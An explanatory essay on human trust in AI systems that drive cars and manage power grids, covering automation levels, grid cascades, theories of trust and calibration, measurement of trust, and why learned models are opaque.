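# Trust in AI-controlled vehicles and power grids: why opaque decisions are a human as well as a technical problem

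## How AI makes decisions in vehicles and power grids

Some cars now use AI models to steer and brake, and some electricity companies use them to forecast demand or to look for ways to route power around an overloaded line. The people who depend on these systems usually cannot find out how they reached a particular decision. Researchers study whether this leads people to trust the systems too much or too little, and how to correct it.

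Engineers class both modern cars and power grids as cyber-physical systems, in which software senses and controls physical equipment. The *Framework for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017), produced by a group convened by the US standards institute NIST, describes these systems in terms of sensing, computation and actuation (making something physical move or switch). These form a loop in which sensors measure the world, software computes a response, brakes or switches carry it out, and the sensors then measure the result. NIST also includes timing in the definition, since a braking command that arrives two seconds late is useless. When many such systems interact, they can produce effects that none would produce alone, and NIST gives a traffic jam as an unwanted example.

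### One decision in a car, one in a grid

Suppose a pedestrian steps off the kerb in front of an automated car. Cameras, and in many vehicles radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses), send readings to the car's computer. In the common modular design, perception software turns those readings into a list of objects with positions and speeds, including the person moving into the lane. Localisation software uses satellite positioning and a map to work out where the car is. Planning software uses both results to choose a path and a speed. In this case it chooses to stop, and the computer brakes the car before anyone inside could question the decision. The process then repeats with new readings.

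Grid decisions are usually slower than driving decisions. Current heats high-voltage lines, so each line has a thermal limit. When the wind picks up, a line out of a windy region can come close to that limit. De Jong, Viebahn and Shapovalova (2025), in *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control*, define congestion as grid components approaching or exceeding their capacity. The usual remedies are redispatch, in which some power stations produce more and others less, and curtailment, in which a wind or solar farm cuts its output. Both are expensive. De Jong and colleagues cite a regulators' estimate that congestion in Europe cost about 4 billion euros in 2023.

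Rerouting electricity is cheaper. Operators can't send it down a chosen line, because it divides among all the available paths according to the laws of physics, but they can redistribute the flow by switching a line off or reconnecting the lines that meet inside a substation. Finding a good change is hard because the number of possible layouts grows exponentially with the size of the grid, most layouts are unworkable, and calculating the effect of each one takes time. Researchers would like to hand this search to AI.

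### What a trained model is

A neural network is a long calculation containing many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes in measurements, multiplies and adds them layer by layer, and outputs other numbers, such as the probability that a patch of an image shows a person. No programmer writes the rule that connects inputs to outputs. Training consists of running the network on examples, measuring the error in each answer, and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce it.

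De Jong and colleagues trained neural networks on a simulated grid with 14 substations. The networks took in the power flows, voltages, line loadings and current layout. For each generator, consumer and line end, they produced a number between 0 and 1 indicating whether to move it to the substation's other busbar (the conductor that joins whatever connects to it). They were trained by imitation learning, which means copying an expert. Here the experts were slower programs that simulated the options and chose the one that best relieved the most heavily loaded line, which provided roughly 196,000 training examples. The trained network is fast because it skips the simulations, but it also leaves no list of rejected options for a person to review.

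In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trying actions in a simulator rather than by copying an expert. It receives a numerical score, the reward, and training makes high-scoring actions more likely. In *Adaptive Line Switching for Cascade Mitigation in Power Systems* (2026), the agent can either switch a line or leave the network alone. Its reward is higher when fewer lines fail and more of the demand is served, and it also takes account of overloaded lines and of the grid breaking into fragments. Designers choose the reward, but the behaviour it produces is not always what they intended. De Jong and colleagues report that agents trained for grid switching often learn to do nothing, because the default layout is mostly satisfactory and better ones are rare.

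### The levels of driving automation

For cars there is a standard scale of who does what. It comes from SAE International, an engineering standards body, and NHTSA's *Levels of Automation*, a summary by the US road-safety regulator, puts it in plain words:

| Level | What the system does | Who watches the road |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings and brief emergency interventions | The driver |
| 1 | Steers, or controls speed | The driver |
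| 2 | Steers and controls speed | The driver, all the time |
| 3 | Drives, but may ask the driver to take over | The system, with the driver available |
| 4 | Drives within limited service areas | The system; no human driver needed |
| 5 | Drives on all roads in all conditions | The system; no human driver needed |

Level 2 is called partial automation. PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a public-education handout, says that people using Level 2 systems "must constantly supervise" and are driving even when their feet are off the pedals and they are not steering. From Level 3 up, it tells the person in the driver's seat, "You are not driving". At Level 4, the level of a robotaxi, nobody in the vehicle has to watch anything as long as the vehicle stays within its operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather, speeds and times of day its makers designed it for.

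The levels of automation are hard to tell apart from how a car behaves. According to SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), vehicles at any level may have crash-avoidance features. A car that brakes for a pedestrian could therefore be an ordinary car with emergency braking, a partially automated one, or a robotaxi. The levels differ in who must notice when the car does not brake, and at Level 2 that is the driver. Advertising has probably added to the confusion. Most of the systems that companies sold as "autonomous" were Level 2 or 3, according to Dong, Cappuccio and colleagues (2023) in *Why Autonomous Vehicles Are Not Ready Yet*.

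### The control room and the cascade

The organisation that runs a high-voltage grid is called a transmission system operator, and the control-room staff who monitor the grid are called operators. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) describes these staff as the backbone of the current system, working with software that collects measurements and manages power flow. Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues found in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) that when a line is congested, operators rely on experience, live and forecast data, and simulations they set up themselves, with little automated help in choosing a remedy. Hendrik Hamann of Brookhaven National Laboratory said at a summit covered in POWER magazine's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* that there can be billions of plausible scenarios, of which operators evaluate a handful.

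Operators most need to prevent cascading failures, in which one fault pushes power onto other equipment and makes that fail too. *Curriculum Based Reinforcement Learning of Grid Topology Controllers to Prevent Thermal Cascading* (2021) describes one on a 14-substation test grid. An overloaded line disconnects, and its power moves to the remaining lines. Two time steps later, a second line disconnects. One step after that, two more disconnect together, loaded to 312% and 174% of their limits, and part of the grid is cut off from the rest.

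Something similar happened in North America on 14 August 2003. Three high-voltage lines in Ohio touched trees and short-circuited. Operators at the utility FirstEnergy did not know the lines were down because they did not know that their control room's alarm system had stopped working properly. Nearby lines then began to overload. Investigators concluded that operators who knew of the trouble could have done several things to curb it, such as warning other utilities, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout*. This was an ordinary alarm failure that involved no neural network, but it is a clear example of people trusting a system without knowing that it had stopped working properly.

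Cascading failures can spread without overloaded lines. The expert panel on the blackout of 28 April 2025 in Spain and Portugal blamed a combination of oscillations, gaps in voltage control and generator disconnections, according to its final report, published by the association of European transmission operators (ENTSO-E, 2026). The collapse took about 90 seconds and cut power to all of mainland Spain and Portugal, according to the trade publication Digital Substation, and restoring supply took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain. Operators may have hours to plan for the next day's congestion, but once a cascade starts they have hardly more time to react than a driver does.

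### Who does the trusting

Trust is roughly the attitude that something will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. At least five kinds of people are in that position with AI-controlled vehicles and power grids, and they have very different amounts of control.

The driver of a partially automated car can brake or take the wheel at any moment. A robotaxi passenger can do much less. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* lists the options: a "Pull Over" command in a Waymo, the same command and a stop button in a Tesla Cybercab, and a button to call support staff in a Zoox. Other road users, such as pedestrians, have no such controls and never agreed to take part. NIST categorizes them as humans whom the system measures and acts upon. A grid operator, like the driver, has the authority to refuse the AI's decision and takes the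 blame if things go wrong, but also has professional training and colleagues in the room. The household is furthest from the decision. RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* describes AI that shifts electricity use to cheaper hours, for instance by delaying a washing machine until evening. The household has to live with the result and with the control room's actions, which it will generally hear about only if the power goes out.

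Engineers say a person is *in the loop* when the system cannot act without them, as when software proposes a switch and an operator must approve it. A person is *on the loop* when the system acts by itself and they supervise, stepping in if something looks wrong. *Human-on-the-Loop Distributed Control of Grid-Interactive Buildings for Demand Response Participation* (2026) proposes on-the-loop control for buildings that adjust their power demand to suit the grid. A facility manager issues a command, and the controllers of the separate buildings coordinate to follow it.

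By this definition the Level 2 driver is on the loop, which is easy to miss because the driver is sitting at the wheel. The car keeps steering unless the driver intervenes, and the driver may have only a second or two to do so. For grids, *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (2026) notes that the EU's AI Act requires human oversight. "Oversight" seems loose enough to cover either arrangement, though the two require quite different things of a person.

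### How far deployment has gone

In late 2026, driverless vehicles operate commercially in some cities. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, opened to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September, bringing its total to 14 cities, as Compton reported in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (2026). It completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California that month, about 51,000 a day, according to the regulator's data in Hubbard's *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026). Privately owned cars have been slower to become driverless. When Dong and colleagues wrote their review, very few private models could legally run at Level 3, and none at Level 4.

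On grids, AI mostly forecasts and advises. Wilden (2026) reports in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* that utilities use it to predict demand and to decide which equipment to maintain first, and that outputs nobody can audit are holding back wider use. One expert told Wilden that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system did and why. In transmission control rooms, the first AI-based decision aid was GridOptions, which suggests switching plans a day ahead for a small part of the Dutch operator TenneT's network. Models that would act on the grid directly are at an earlier stage. For example, *AI-Driven Stabilization in Power Grids through Controlling Line Admittances* (2026) reports an average 53% reduction in frequency fluctuations on a simplified model of the UK grid.

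Utilities may use more AI than outsiders know. Connecticut's attorney general has asked for a review, arguing that the extent of AI use by utilities there is not public, according to WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (2026). New York's regulator has ordered utilities to report their AI use twice a year, as WXXI News reported in *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (2026).

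### The argument about opacity and trust

*Building Trust in AI-Driven Decision Making for Cyber-Physical Systems (CPS)* (Mhapsekar, Umrani et al., 2024) makes the common argument that AI systems are often "black boxes", that this undermines trust and slows their adoption, and that software that explains its outputs would help. The paper focuses mainly on too little trust. In one of its examples, from the dairy industry, distrust of the predictions has held back neural networks that could detect adulterated milk. In a car or a control room, too much trust is at least as serious a worry.

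1. Users cannot see how the system makes its decisions.
2. Their trust is therefore not tied to what the system can actually do.
3. Errors in either direction cause harm. People who trust too much stop watching, and people who trust too little refuse or override a system that would have done better than they did.
4. A more accurate model does not by itself cure these errors.
5. Transparency, together with awareness of the system's limits, does.

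## What trust is and when it is warranted

Saying that someone trusts a car too much means comparing the person's attitude with the car's capability. People can easily confuse the two because everyday English uses "trust" for the attitude, for the quality in the car that justifies it, and for the act of letting go of the wheel.

The previous section's definition of trust as an attitude comes from Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, and is one of the most cited in the field. They call having something to lose "vulnerability", and their definition covers trust in both people and machines. In earlier management research, *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, in the expectation that it will do something important, whether or not one can monitor or control it.

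Both definitions require the person to have something at stake. Someone who watches a self-driving car from behind a fence may believe that it works, but is not trusting it with anything. The definitions differ on how closely trust is tied to action. Mayer and colleagues define trust as a readiness to act, while Lee and See treat it as something that comes before that readiness, because a person's readiness to use a machine also depends on things like how busy they are and how well they think they could do the job themselves.

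### From belief to behaviour

Lee and See borrow a sequence from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude leads to an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust is the attitude, and reliance is the behaviour. For example, a driver who has used a Level 2 system for a month believes that it keeps its lane and slows with the traffic, and so feels comfortable with it. They decide to use it on the way home, then switch it on and take their feet off the pedals.

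Any of these steps can fail to lead to the next. The driver may trust the system but never find a quiet moment to switch it on. People can also rely on someone or something they don't trust. Mayer and colleagues describe an employee who cooperates with a distrusted colleague because a powerful manager would punish the colleague for any double-dealing. A grid operator might likewise follow a program's advice because company procedure requires it.

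Trustworthiness is the system's actual fitness for a given task under given conditions, and is not part of the sequence. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) point out in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* that engineers can build a safe and reliable system but cannot program people's trust in it. People infer trustworthiness from whatever cues they have, which may have little to do with how well the system works.

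Overtrust is trust that exceeds what the system can do, and undertrust is trust that falls short of it. The corresponding behaviours are misuse and disuse. Misuse here means relying on automation when that is inappropriate, often by unknowingly breaking one of its designers' assumptions. For example, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty relied on a faulty navigation system for 24 hours as the ship drifted off course and eventually ran aground. Disuse means rejecting automation that would have helped, as some paper-mill operators did with automatic controllers. Lee and See give both examples. Overtrust makes misuse more likely but does not guarantee it, since a driver who greatly overestimates the car may still watch the road out of habit.

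### What trust rests on

Lee and See sort the information people base their trust on into performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the automation does, including its record so far. Process is how it works and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether the person is using it as intended. An operator judging a program that proposes grid switching could ask how often its past plans worked in simulation, how it searches for them, and whether its designers meant it for planning a day ahead or for handling emergencies.

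These headings roughly match ability, integrity and benevolence, the qualities that Mayer and colleagues say people look for in each other. Benevolence fits least well, because a machine has no goodwill toward anyone. Lee and See answer that automation embodies its designers' intentions.

People also reason from one kind of information to another, taking a good record as a sign of a sound mechanism. Trust tends to be more stable when it rests on several kinds of information rather than one. Close relationships often begin with seeing whether the other person is predictable, and something like faith comes much later. With automation, the order can be reversed. In an experiment by Muir and Moray, operators who had read a description of what the automation was for began with a high level of faith in it, and only later gained a sense that it was dependable and predictable. Someone who has just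 bought a new car is in much the same position.

An opaque model gives users little information about how it reaches its decisions. They can still consider its track record and stated purpose, but people disagree about whether these alone can support trust.

### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Calibration is the match between a person's trust and the system's capability. Lee and See plot trust on the vertical axis and capability on the horizontal axis. Calibrated trust lies on the diagonal, with overtrust above it and undertrust below. Resolution is how precisely trust follows changes in capability. When resolution is poor, a large drop in capability produces only a small drop in trust.

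Specificity describes what the trust is attached to. A driver with high functional specificity trusts the car's lane-keeping and its reading of traffic lights to different degrees. With high temporal specificity, the driver's trust also changes with the car's ability from moment to moment. The FirstEnergy operators of 2003 lacked temporal specificity, since they kept trusting their alarm system after it had failed.

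People are fairly good at judging each part of a system separately, which is called functional specificity. In experiments with a simulated pasteurisation plant, a fault in one automatic controller lowered operators' trust in that controller but not in similar, independent ones. People are slower to adjust their trust as a machine's performance changes over time. Lee and Moray found that a fault had its largest effect on trust immediately, and that the remaining effect faded gradually. Their equation accounted for 60% to 86% of the variation in how much operators relied on the automation. This lag does little harm when a machine's ability changes over weeks, but it is more dangerous when a car drives into fog and loses ability in seconds.

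Trust depends on the kind of fault as well as its size. A small fault with unpredictable results damaged trust more than a large constant error, which makes sense because people can learn to compensate for a constant error.

People who trust readily do not necessarily overtrust. In one study that Lee and See cite, people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation detected 53.4% of its failures when its reliability stayed constant, while the others detected 18.7%. Lee and See suggest that people who trust readily may also be better at adjusting their trust, though they offer this as something to investigate.

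### Trust and mere reliance

Philosophers usually use "trust" to mean more than reliance. Annette Baier wrote in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) that "trusting can be betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). For example, a person can be betrayed by a friend who lies but only disappointed by a shelf that collapses. The encyclopedia adds that people who monitor and constrain others, and give them no chance to prove themselves, may rely on them but do not trust them. By that standard, a Level 2 driver who obeys the manual and watches the road the whole time rightly withholds trust from the car.

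Most philosophers think of trust as reliance plus some extra factor, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, but they disagree about what that factor is. Some say it is the trusted person's goodwill, while Katherine Hawley says it is a commitment. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* retells her example of someone who regularly brings too much lunch to work because they are a bad judge of quantities. A hungry colleague might come to rely on the leftovers, but the person never promised any, so they wouldn't betray the colleague by bringing a smaller lunch.

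Machines seem to fail both tests, since a braking system has no goodwill and makes no promises. Some philosophers conclude that it is a mistake to speak of trusting AI, because people only rely on the machine and trust, if anyone, the people responsible for it. Mayer and colleagues similarly say that a farmer who plants crops takes a risk on the rain but does not trust the weather, because there is no other party to be vulnerable to.

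A car has a maker that advertises it, writes its manual and can change its software. If the maker hides a known fault, it is fair to say that it has betrayed the driver. The objection is therefore right about who is to blame and who has broken a promise, but it is less help to a driver deciding whether to hand over control on a particular road. Honest, careful engineers can build a car that fails in fog, so trusting them does not settle whether to trust the car there. Training makes trust in the maker an even weaker guide to whether to trust the machine, because designers do not always get the behaviour they wanted, as with the grid-switching agents that learned to do nothing.

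Ordinary people do not keep to the philosophers' usage of "trust". Everett and colleagues cite a preprint whose participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". This is evidence about how people think, and Everett and colleagues allow that the participants may, strictly speaking, be mistaken.

Lee and See describe an experiment by Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan in which participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and could hand over control of a pump. Some believed they were handing it to an automatic controller and others to a human colleague, but everyone got the same automatic controller. In both groups, trust dropped quickly when the controller's performance declined. Trust was more closely related to the decision to delegate when people thought they were dealing with a machine. When they thought they were dealing with a colleague, the decision also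 depended on how trustworthy they thought they themselves appeared. The experimenters suggest this is because people feel solely responsible for what a machine does, but feel they share responsibility with a colleague.

People's attitude to machines is therefore close enough to trust to guide what they do, even though the machine has no attitude to them in return. This is enough for people to overtrust or undertrust a machine. The word "reliance" can still cause confusion, because philosophers and engineers use it differently. In philosophy, "mere reliance" is dependence without the extra factor that distinguishes trust, while in engineering, reliance is the behaviour of letting the system act.

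### Warranted trust

People's trust in a machine can match its ability by luck, so the source of that trust matters. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020) define trust in terms of a contract, meaning any explicit or implicit understanding of what a system will do. A system is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can keep it. A person trusts the system to keep the contract if they believe it can and accept being vulnerable to what it does. That trust is warranted if the system's trustworthiness causes it. The test is whether the person's trust would change if the system became better or worse at keeping the contract.

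Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a polished interface. Good interfaces often accompany good models, because both cost money. But if a user's trust comes from the interface, it is unwarranted, because it would stay the same even if someone crippled the model. The same would hold for a driver whose confidence comes from a crisp dashboard animation of the surrounding traffic. Jacovi's team proposes measuring people's trust, making the model worse or better, and then measuring trust again. The size of the change indicates how much of the trust was warranted.

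They also imagine a model that is right half the time on yes-or-no questions, which is no better than chance. An explanation then shows that it does well on some kinds of case and badly on others. The model's accuracy has not changed, but the user has gained resolution, meaning they can now trust it on the cases it handles well.

Jacovi and colleagues treat warranted trust as more or less the same thing as calibrated trust, which seems to overlook cases where the two differ. A driver might revise their opinion of the car after every lapse but always rate it a little too highly. Their trust is warranted because the car's ability causes it, but it is still overtrust. Another driver might rely on a brochure figure that happens to be correct, so their trust is calibrated but unwarranted. Jacovi and colleagues accept that unwarranted trust of this kind will not be betrayed, but it is safe only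 until a software update changes the car and makes the brochure figure wrong.

*Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (2022) builds on the distinction by setting out how trust and distrust can each be warranted or unwarranted. It argues that designers should try to avoid both unwarranted trust and unwarranted distrust instead of simply raising trust. Distrust can be the right result. It helps make an imperfect car usable, because a driver who distrusts the car in fog can still use it in clear weather.

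Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023), in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, class trust that comes from a system's reputation or human-like appearance as unwarranted, because neither affects how reliable the system is. That seems fair for a human-like voice but doubtful for reputation. If a robotaxi company's reputation grew out of its safety record, a worse record would damage the reputation and then the trust, which passes the test that Jacovi and colleagues set. However, the reputation could take months to reflect a bad software release. An agreed definition of appropriate trust might settle such points, but Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, found that researchers did not have one.

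### A rule for relying

How capable a machine needs to be depends on the alternative, which is usually a person. Suppose something happens on the road that needs handling. Let p be the machine's chance of handling it, q the person's chance, L the loss if it goes wrong, and c the cost of stepping in, such as effort or an operator's time. A person who relies on the machine faces an expected loss of (1 − p)L. One who steps in faces (1 − q)L + c. Relying is the better choice when

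(1 − p)L < (1 − q)L + c,

which simplifies to

(q − p)L < c.

A person should rely on the machine unless their advantage over it, multiplied by the stakes, exceeds the downside of stepping in. If the machine is at least as good as the person and stepping in has any downside, the person should rely on it however high the stakes are.

Now suppose that a car handles 99.9% of events in clear weather and 90% in fog, and that 2% of driving is in fog. Its average is 0.98 × 0.999 + 0.02 × 0.90, or about 99.7%. The driver handles 99% of events in any weather. A driver who trusts the car to get 99.7% of events right is perfectly calibrated overall, and because 99.7% is better than 99%, the rule tells this driver to rely on it. In fog that is wrong. There the driver's advantage is 0.99 − 0.90 = 0.09, so the driver should take over whenever a failure would cost more than about 11 times the trouble of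 stepping in, as any serious crash would. Over 100,000 events, the choices work out like this:

| What the driver does | Failures in clear weather | Failures in fog | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always relies on the car | 98 | 200 | 298 |
| Never relies on the car | 980 | 20 | 1,000 |
| Relies in clear weather, takes over in fog | 98 | 20 | 118 |

The driver who knows only the average has two-thirds of their failures in 2% of their driving. This driver lacks resolution. Better calibration would not help, because the average is already correct. Refusing the car altogether is even worse, at least with these numbers.

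The rule compares the machine with the person present. If fog cut this driver's success rate to 85%, relying on the car would be right even though it fails one time in ten. Stopping would probably be better than either, but the rule doesn't include that option. q can also change while the machine is in charge, because a driver who has spent ten minutes looking at a phone is worse at taking over than one who has been watching. Relying on the car can therefore make further reliance look like the better choice. For a grid operator with hours to check tomorrow's switching plan, c is small compared with L, so a slight advantage over the software justifies stepping in. In a collapse that lasts 90 seconds, the operator's chance of success, q, may be close to zero.

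People act on their estimates of p and q, and they can get either one wrong. Their estimate of q is their self-confidence. Lee and See describe a study of a navigation aid in which errors reduced drivers' trust and reliance more in a familiar city, where the drivers were surer of themselves. In another study, the automation was based on the participants' own behaviour and performed exactly as well as they did, yet they had more confidence in themselves than in the automation. Disuse can therefore come from overrating oneself, even without undertrust of the machine. This weakens the argument that transparency cures disuse, because more information about the machine may not correct people's opinions of their own driving.

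Even the best policy in the table results in 118 failures, so a crash under automation does not by itself show that the driver trusted the car too much. That judgment also depends on what the driver could have known and done at the time.

### How researchers measure trust

Researchers cannot observe an attitude such as trust directly, so many studies use questionnaires. Of the 96 papers that Wischnewski and colleagues surveyed, 16 used the Trust in Automation Scale, while some others asked a single question. Researchers also record behaviour, such as how often drivers take over, where they look, or how often people accept a program's advice. *Quantifying Calibration* (Goroza, McCarthy-Bui and colleagues, 2025) lists nine such behaviours from an earlier review, including how long people take to decide and how often they check the machine's work.

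These measures can disagree because they capture different parts of the sequence from belief to behaviour. Questionnaires often mix the parts by asking both whether a system is reliable and whether the person trusts it. Behaviour also has causes besides trust. *Explicating the trust process for effective human interaction with artificial intelligence* (2025), from the US Air Force Research Laboratory, allows for this in its model. A driver who trusts the car may still watch the road because a camera in the cabin sounds an alarm when they look away, or take over because their exit is coming up.

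Everett and colleagues describe how people's stated trust in AI can be higher or lower than their behaviour suggests. Some people say they trust an AI system but do not use it, perhaps because they are anxious or think the risk is high. In one cross-cultural study, people said they trusted AI advisers on moral questions less than human ones, yet changed their judgements by similar amounts after advice from either.

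The reliance rule suggests a further reason. Trust comes in degrees, but a driver must either take over or not. Suppose two drivers each expect to handle 99% of events themselves, and one thinks the car would handle 80% while the other thinks 95%. Their questionnaire answers could differ clearly, but both should take over when a crash is at stake. If they instead thought the car would handle 98.5% and 99.5%, their answers would look almost the same, but the first driver would take over and the second would leave the car in control.

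According to Jacovi and colleagues, a person must perceive some risk in order to trust. Yet all the studies in the survey by Wischnewski and colleagues took place online or in laboratories, where a simulated crash injures nobody. Some experimenters pay participants for good performance to give them something to lose, but losing a payment is a much smaller risk than being injured on a motorway.

Measuring calibration is even harder, because it means comparing trust with capability. Researchers most often give people one system with high reliability and one with low reliability, then check whether they trust the reliable one more. Wischnewski and colleagues object that this shows only that people can tell the systems apart, since people might overtrust both. Correlating trust with reliability is better, but people whose trust rises and falls with a system's reliability may still overreact to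 each change.

A stricter method defines the ideal behaviour in advance. Jensen and colleagues asked participants to find dangerous vehicles in a set of images, either checking each image themselves or delegating it to an automated aid. They could calculate how many images a participant should delegate from the aid's reliability and the rewards for speed and accuracy. In one case, delegating 18 images counted as overtrust and delegating 10 as undertrust. The standard is clear, but it equates reliance with trust, and a participant who delegated 18 images may simply have wanted less work.

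Goroza and colleagues designed a game to separate the two. Players sort shapes on a conveyor belt and decide what share of the work to give to a robot called Otto, which can sort 20%, 50% or 80% of shapes in time, depending on the round. The belt stops every 20 pieces, and players rate how much they trust Otto and how much they trust themselves. The 2025 paper describes the design and has no results yet. The game puts trust, reliance and capability on comparable scales, but equal numbers would not prove good judgement. When Otto can sort half the shapes, giving it half the work may not be best, because the best share also depends on how many shapes the player would miss.

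## Why the decisions are opaque and how opacity creates risk

In the conveyor-belt game, the experimenters set the robot's ability, so they knew how much trust it deserved. The makers of a driving model, however, have to discover its ability by testing, because they can't work out from the model's weights when the car will do the wrong thing. This is part of what people mean by opacity, the condition in which a person cannot find out why a system produced a given output.

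### Secrecy, expertise and the model itself

Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016) distinguishes three sources of opacity. Companies and governments keep some algorithms secret, most people lack the expertise to read an algorithm, and the scale and form of a learned model can prevent even an expert with full access from understanding it. Burrell gives the example of a neural network that recognizes handwritten digits. A person might explain that a figure is a 9 because it has a closed loop above a stroke, but the network does not divide the task into steps like "find the loop", so printing out its weights would not provide that kind of explanation.

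| | Secrecy | Lack of expertise | Scale and form of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver or passenger | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Grid operator | Often, when a supplier owns the software | Partly: knows power systems, but seldom machine learning | Yes |
| Regulator | Partly: can demand documents, but depends on what the company reports | Partly | Yes |
| Maker | Only for parts it buys from others | Rarely | Yes |

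Publishing the software would deal with secrecy, and training would help with a lack of expertise. Neither would do much to explain the model itself, which is opaque even to the people who built it.

A company's secrecy can do serious harm. In October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by General Motors' subsidiary Cruise. The robotaxi ran over her, stopped, and then dragged her 20 feet while pulling over. Cruise left the dragging out of its reports to the federal regulator, and later admitted filing a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine, according to FreightWaves' *Why Robotaxis Keep Failing While AV Trucks Take the Slow Road*. Even a perfectly readable driving model would not have helped the regulator, because Cruise withheld what the car had done.

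### Randomness, unpredictability and error

Opacity and randomness are different properties. A trained network with fixed weights is usually not random, since the same image produces the same output each time, but it is still opaque. A random system can also be easy to understand. Suppose every home car charger in a city waits a random number of minutes before starting, so that they don't all switch on when the cheap night rate begins. Anyone can understand that rule, though nobody can predict when a particular charger will start.

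Opacity is also different from unpredictability. Engineers know the physical laws behind a cascading failure, but its path is hard to predict because a small difference in the load on one line can decide which line fails next. A driver whose car brakes under the same bridge every morning can predict the braking but has no idea why it happens.

Error is also different from opacity. According to FreightWaves, the Cruise car's sensors did not detect the woman underneath it, and the software then followed its instruction to pull over after a collision. The result was terrible, but investigators could explain how it happened. An opaque model may be right nearly all the time, but its users cannot tell beforehand which cases it will get wrong.

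### What engineers can inspect in a car

If an automated car fails to brake for a cyclist crossing at dusk, how much an engineer can learn about the cause depends on the car's design.

In the modular design, which usually has a prediction program between perception and planning, the engineer can check what each program recorded. The perception program may have left the cyclist off its list of objects, the prediction program may have wrongly predicted that the cyclist would wait at the kerb, or the planner may have left too small a gap despite a correct prediction. These records help the engineer locate the fault, but they don't always explain it. If the perception program is a neural network, the engineer can see that it missed the cyclist but still not know what about the scene caused the miss.

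An end-to-end design replaces these programs with one network that takes in camera images and outputs a path. The network has no list of objects to look up unless its designers add one. The engineer can replay the scene with the cyclist moved or the light made brighter and see how the path changes, but it can take many such experiments to identify one cause.

A vision-language-action model also takes in images and outputs a path, but writes out reasons in words along the way. The engineer might read that a cyclist is crossing from the left and that the car should slow down. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys 130 methods that give driving models some form of intermediate reasoning, and describes readability as the main advantage of using language for it. People can compare the text with traffic rules or show it to passengers.

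However, the text may have little to do with the driving. Tang and colleagues warn that a separate part of the system may produce the path, which would make the text a rationalisation, and researchers have to test whether it is anything more. Words are also an imprecise way to describe a road. Language distinguishes a bin from a stalled car, but a driver steers around both and needs to know where they are to within a few centimetres. A model could describe the cyclist correctly and still place them a metre from their real position.

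Writing out its reasoning also slows a model down. One system in the survey, OneVL, keeps its reasoning as internal numbers. It scored 88.84 on a driving benchmark and took 4.46 seconds, while a comparison version that wrote its reasoning out scored 88.29 and took 6.58 seconds. A car at 50 km/h travels about 29 metres in the extra 2.12 seconds. Some developers therefore use written reasoning to train a model and then have it drive without writing any. If that approach becomes standard, driving models may produce readable reasons only during training.

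### What operators can inspect on a grid

Suppose a high-voltage line is carrying 20 megawatts (MW) more than its limit. A rule-based controller might follow the rule "if this line exceeds its limit for ten minutes, cut the output of the wind farm that feeds it". An operator can read the rule, see why it was triggered, and notice that it would not help if the wind farm were already off.

An optimiser is a program that searches for the cheapest action satisfying a set of equations. Suppose power station A, on the crowded side of the line, produces electricity for 30 euros per megawatt-hour and station B, on the other side, for 110. Moving 1 MW of production from A to B takes 0.5 MW off the line, so removing the 20 MW overload requires moving 40 MW, at an extra cost of 40 × 80 = 3,200 euros an hour. The optimiser can also calculate that one more megawatt of capacity on the line would save 160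 euros an hour. With thousands of lines, nobody could follow the whole calculation by hand, but the operator can still see which limit is forcing the decision, or change a limit and run it again. An error in the equations, such as an outdated limit for the line, will make the answer wrong, but an engineer can find it.

A reinforcement-learning agent might instead recommend moving one end of a different line to the substation's other busbar. Its designers know the reward they used in training, but the operator can't work out from that reward why the agent ranked this change highest today. The operator can simulate the change to see whether it relieves the overload, but one successful simulation is little help in predicting which of tomorrow's recommendations will be bad.

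### Confident errors in unfamiliar conditions

People can often work out when a written rule will fail by reading it, but the makers of a learned model mostly find out through testing and incidents on the road. In 2026 Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles because the software could slow a car down and then drive it into standing water on higher-speed roads (NHTSA, 2026). The recall covered software produced as far back as March 2022, so the weakness may have been there for four years. Waymo did not yet have a full repair, so it updated its maps and tightened the weather limits on where its cars could drive.

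Faults can also go unnoticed for years in ordinary code, and a recall notice alone can't establish that a neural network was responsible. But learned models have a particular weakness in unfamiliar conditions. Engineers use the term *distribution shift* for a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it receives in use. A model may not become less confident when this happens.

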